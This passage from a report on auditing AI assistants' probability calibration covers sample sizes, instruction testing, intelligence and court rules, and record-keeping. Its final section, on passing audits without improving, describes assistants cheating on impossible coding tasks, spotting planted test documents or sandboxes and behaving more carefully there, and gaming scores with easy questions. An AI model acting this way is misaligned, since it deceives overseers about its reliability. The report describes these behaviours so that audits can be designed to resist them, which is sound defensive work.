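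Rare, high-stakes questions rarely come up often enough to build a sufficient record. An agency that makes ten such judgements a year would need more than 18 years to collect 185, and it would have replaced the model many times by then. Even if the last twenty claims were all true, the model's underlying accuracy could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A decision-maker can ask whether a rate of 86%, rather than the assistant's stated 95%, would change the decision. Someone who orders an inspection whenever the probability is above 12.5% would still order it, but someone who needs 95% before publishing an accusation shouldn't rely on the stated figure alone. That person can look for more evidence about the claim itself, and the auditor can add scores from more common questions that the assistant answers in the same way. Those scores are weaker evidence, because calibration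 often carries over poorly from one subject to another. The copy, removal and planted-document tests matter most here because they don't require waiting for outcomes.

### Deciding whether an instruction helps

Audits can also show whether a proposed fix works. In the study by Shao and colleagues, telling models to count each source once made some more accurate and others less accurate. The researchers therefore propose that developers test such an instruction on their own system before adopting it.

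The developers take cases with known outcomes and run the assistant on each one twice, with and without the instruction. They then subtract the Brier score with the instruction from the score without it. A positive difference means that the instruction helped. The developers don't need to know the correct probability for any case. Each expected score contains the same unavoidable term, $p(1-p)$, which cancels when they subtract:

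$$\text{expected gain}=(q_{\text{without}}-p)^2-(q_{\text{with}}-p)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated probability and $p$ the correct one.

The instruction also makes prompts longer and may make answers longer. The developers therefore set a minimum improvement in Brier score that would justify the extra length, and adopt the instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the improvement lies above that minimum.

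Outcomes add noise, so this takes a fair number of cases. Suppose the assistant states 97% when the right confidence is 78%, roughly as Haiku did with copies, and the instruction fully corrects the error. The gain is 0.036, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 150 independent cases. If the developers need to show a gain of at least 0.01 to justify the instruction, they need about 285 cases.

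If the system already estimates how reliable and how dependent its sources are, the developers can avoid this noise by generating artificial cases from those estimates, calculating the exact probability for each, and measuring how far the assistant's answers are from it. This requires no real outcomes, but the result is only as good as the estimates. The comparison is also cheap. It takes 5,952 requests on the researchers' artificial worlds, and their entire study used more than twice as many requests per model and cost between $0.43 and $80.06 for each of the four commercial models.

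Whether the instruction helps depends on how often the assistant's reports are copies. For Haiku, it improved the score by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened it by about as much when they were independent. If every case were one or the other, the instruction would help overall only if more than about 49% of cases involved copies. Metales and colleagues linked about 19% of news articles to a near-copy at another outlet, but a web search on one topic may return a much higher share.

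Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison after any change to the model or the prompt. Some companies update a model without changing its name, so developers should also rerun the same archived cases at regular intervals. They should repeat the other tests on the same occasions, because one model's track record is weak evidence about its successor.

### What intelligence agencies and courts require

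US intelligence agencies have the most direct rules on auditing. ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires each agency to audit its AI periodically for performance and for compliance with the relevant guidance. Agencies must also test for unexpected changes in performance, register every model, and keep data traceable from input to output where practicable. Staff remain responsible for any analysis that uses AI and must be able to challenge or reject its recommendations.

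The directive requires that AI be designed, where relevant, so that staff can follow the analytic standards, including ODNI's Directive 203, which separates statements of likelihood from statements of confidence. But it doesn't require evidence that stated probabilities are calibrated. An agency's performance audits could include calibration or measure only speed and accuracy. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

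The directive based its minimum risk practices on a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the replacement as a way to speed up adoption while keeping AI systems robust and controllable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the new memorandum also calls for standardised methods of testing and validating AI for national security. A calibration requirement would fit naturally into those methods.

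In US federal courts, experts who rely on AI must already show that their methods are reliable. The rules are less clear when no expert presents the output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft under which a party offering AI output at trial without an expert witness would have to meet the same standards as for expert testimony. The party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain to the court how the system works. Under the accompanying note, judges would be expected to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it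 keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have examined it. The note also mentions studies that show a "low rate of error".

An assistant can have a low error rate and still be poorly calibrated. If it is wrong 5% of the time but states 99.9% confidence in every answer, it will mislead a jury. A court that followed the note could admit the output without learning whether the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

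The draft is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee recommended no action in May 2026 and that the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the project. In Canada, Ontario is also writing civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, expected the text in November.

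Neither the intelligence directive nor the American draft rule requires evidence of calibration, so a decision-maker who wants that evidence has to ask for it.

### Who can audit, and with what records

Directive 505 leaves the audit to the agency that uses the AI. The agency can see classified documents and past judgements that outsiders can't, but it may not want to find that its own assistant is unreliable. An independent evaluator has less reason to be lenient but needs more help getting access to those records. In court, the opposing party has the strongest motive to look for faults, which is one reason the draft rule's note includes the question of whether that party can get access to the system.

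The auditor needs these records for each judgement:

- the question, the date and the rule for deciding later whether the claim was true
- the probability and the statement about its basis, saved before anyone knew the outcome
- a copy of every document the assistant retrieved, including those it didn't cite
- how it grouped the documents by origin, and why
- the prior, the reliabilities and the value of $\rho$, if it used them
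- the prompt, the model version and its settings

Web pages change, so without saved copies nobody can repeat the copy and removal tests on the original evidence. The list of judgements must also be complete, because an assistant's record will look excellent if someone has kept only its successes. Intelligence agencies would have to extend their current practices to meet this standard. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that existing rules on describing sources should also cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing the model.

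### Passing the audit without improving

Once developers know the tests, they can train an assistant to pass them. Bowkis and colleagues describe more generally how training AI research systems on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

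An assistant could pass each part of the audit without judging evidence well. It could pass the copy test by learning to spot word-for-word duplicates while still counting paraphrases as new evidence. It could learn to recognise the auditor's false documents by their style, or notice that it is in a sandbox and become more careful there. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the purpose of a test to the model taking it. To score well on past judgements, an assistant could stick to easy questions or state the base rate every time.

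The auditor can make these shortcuts less useful by varying the material. The copies should include paraphrases, translations and news articles that add a detail or two, always alongside new independent reports. The false documents should differ in style, number and position. For scored judgements, the auditor should choose the questions in advance, count refusals, and compare the result with the base rate for each type of question.

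The auditor should also keep some cases secret. Shah and Ozgur withheld much of their collection because others could use their methods to produce misinformation, and this also makes the collection harder to train on. If an assistant does much better on published cases than on secret ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the published cases. The auditor needs about 435 independent cases in each set to distinguish 95% accuracy on the published cases from 90% on the secret ones.

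An overconfident assistant can also pass through repeated attempts. An assistant whose claims are true 90% of the time has about a 20% chance of passing the 185-judgement test for a stated 95%. If a developer enters five such versions, each with new judgements, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The auditor should therefore record every attempt and report the failures together with the pass.
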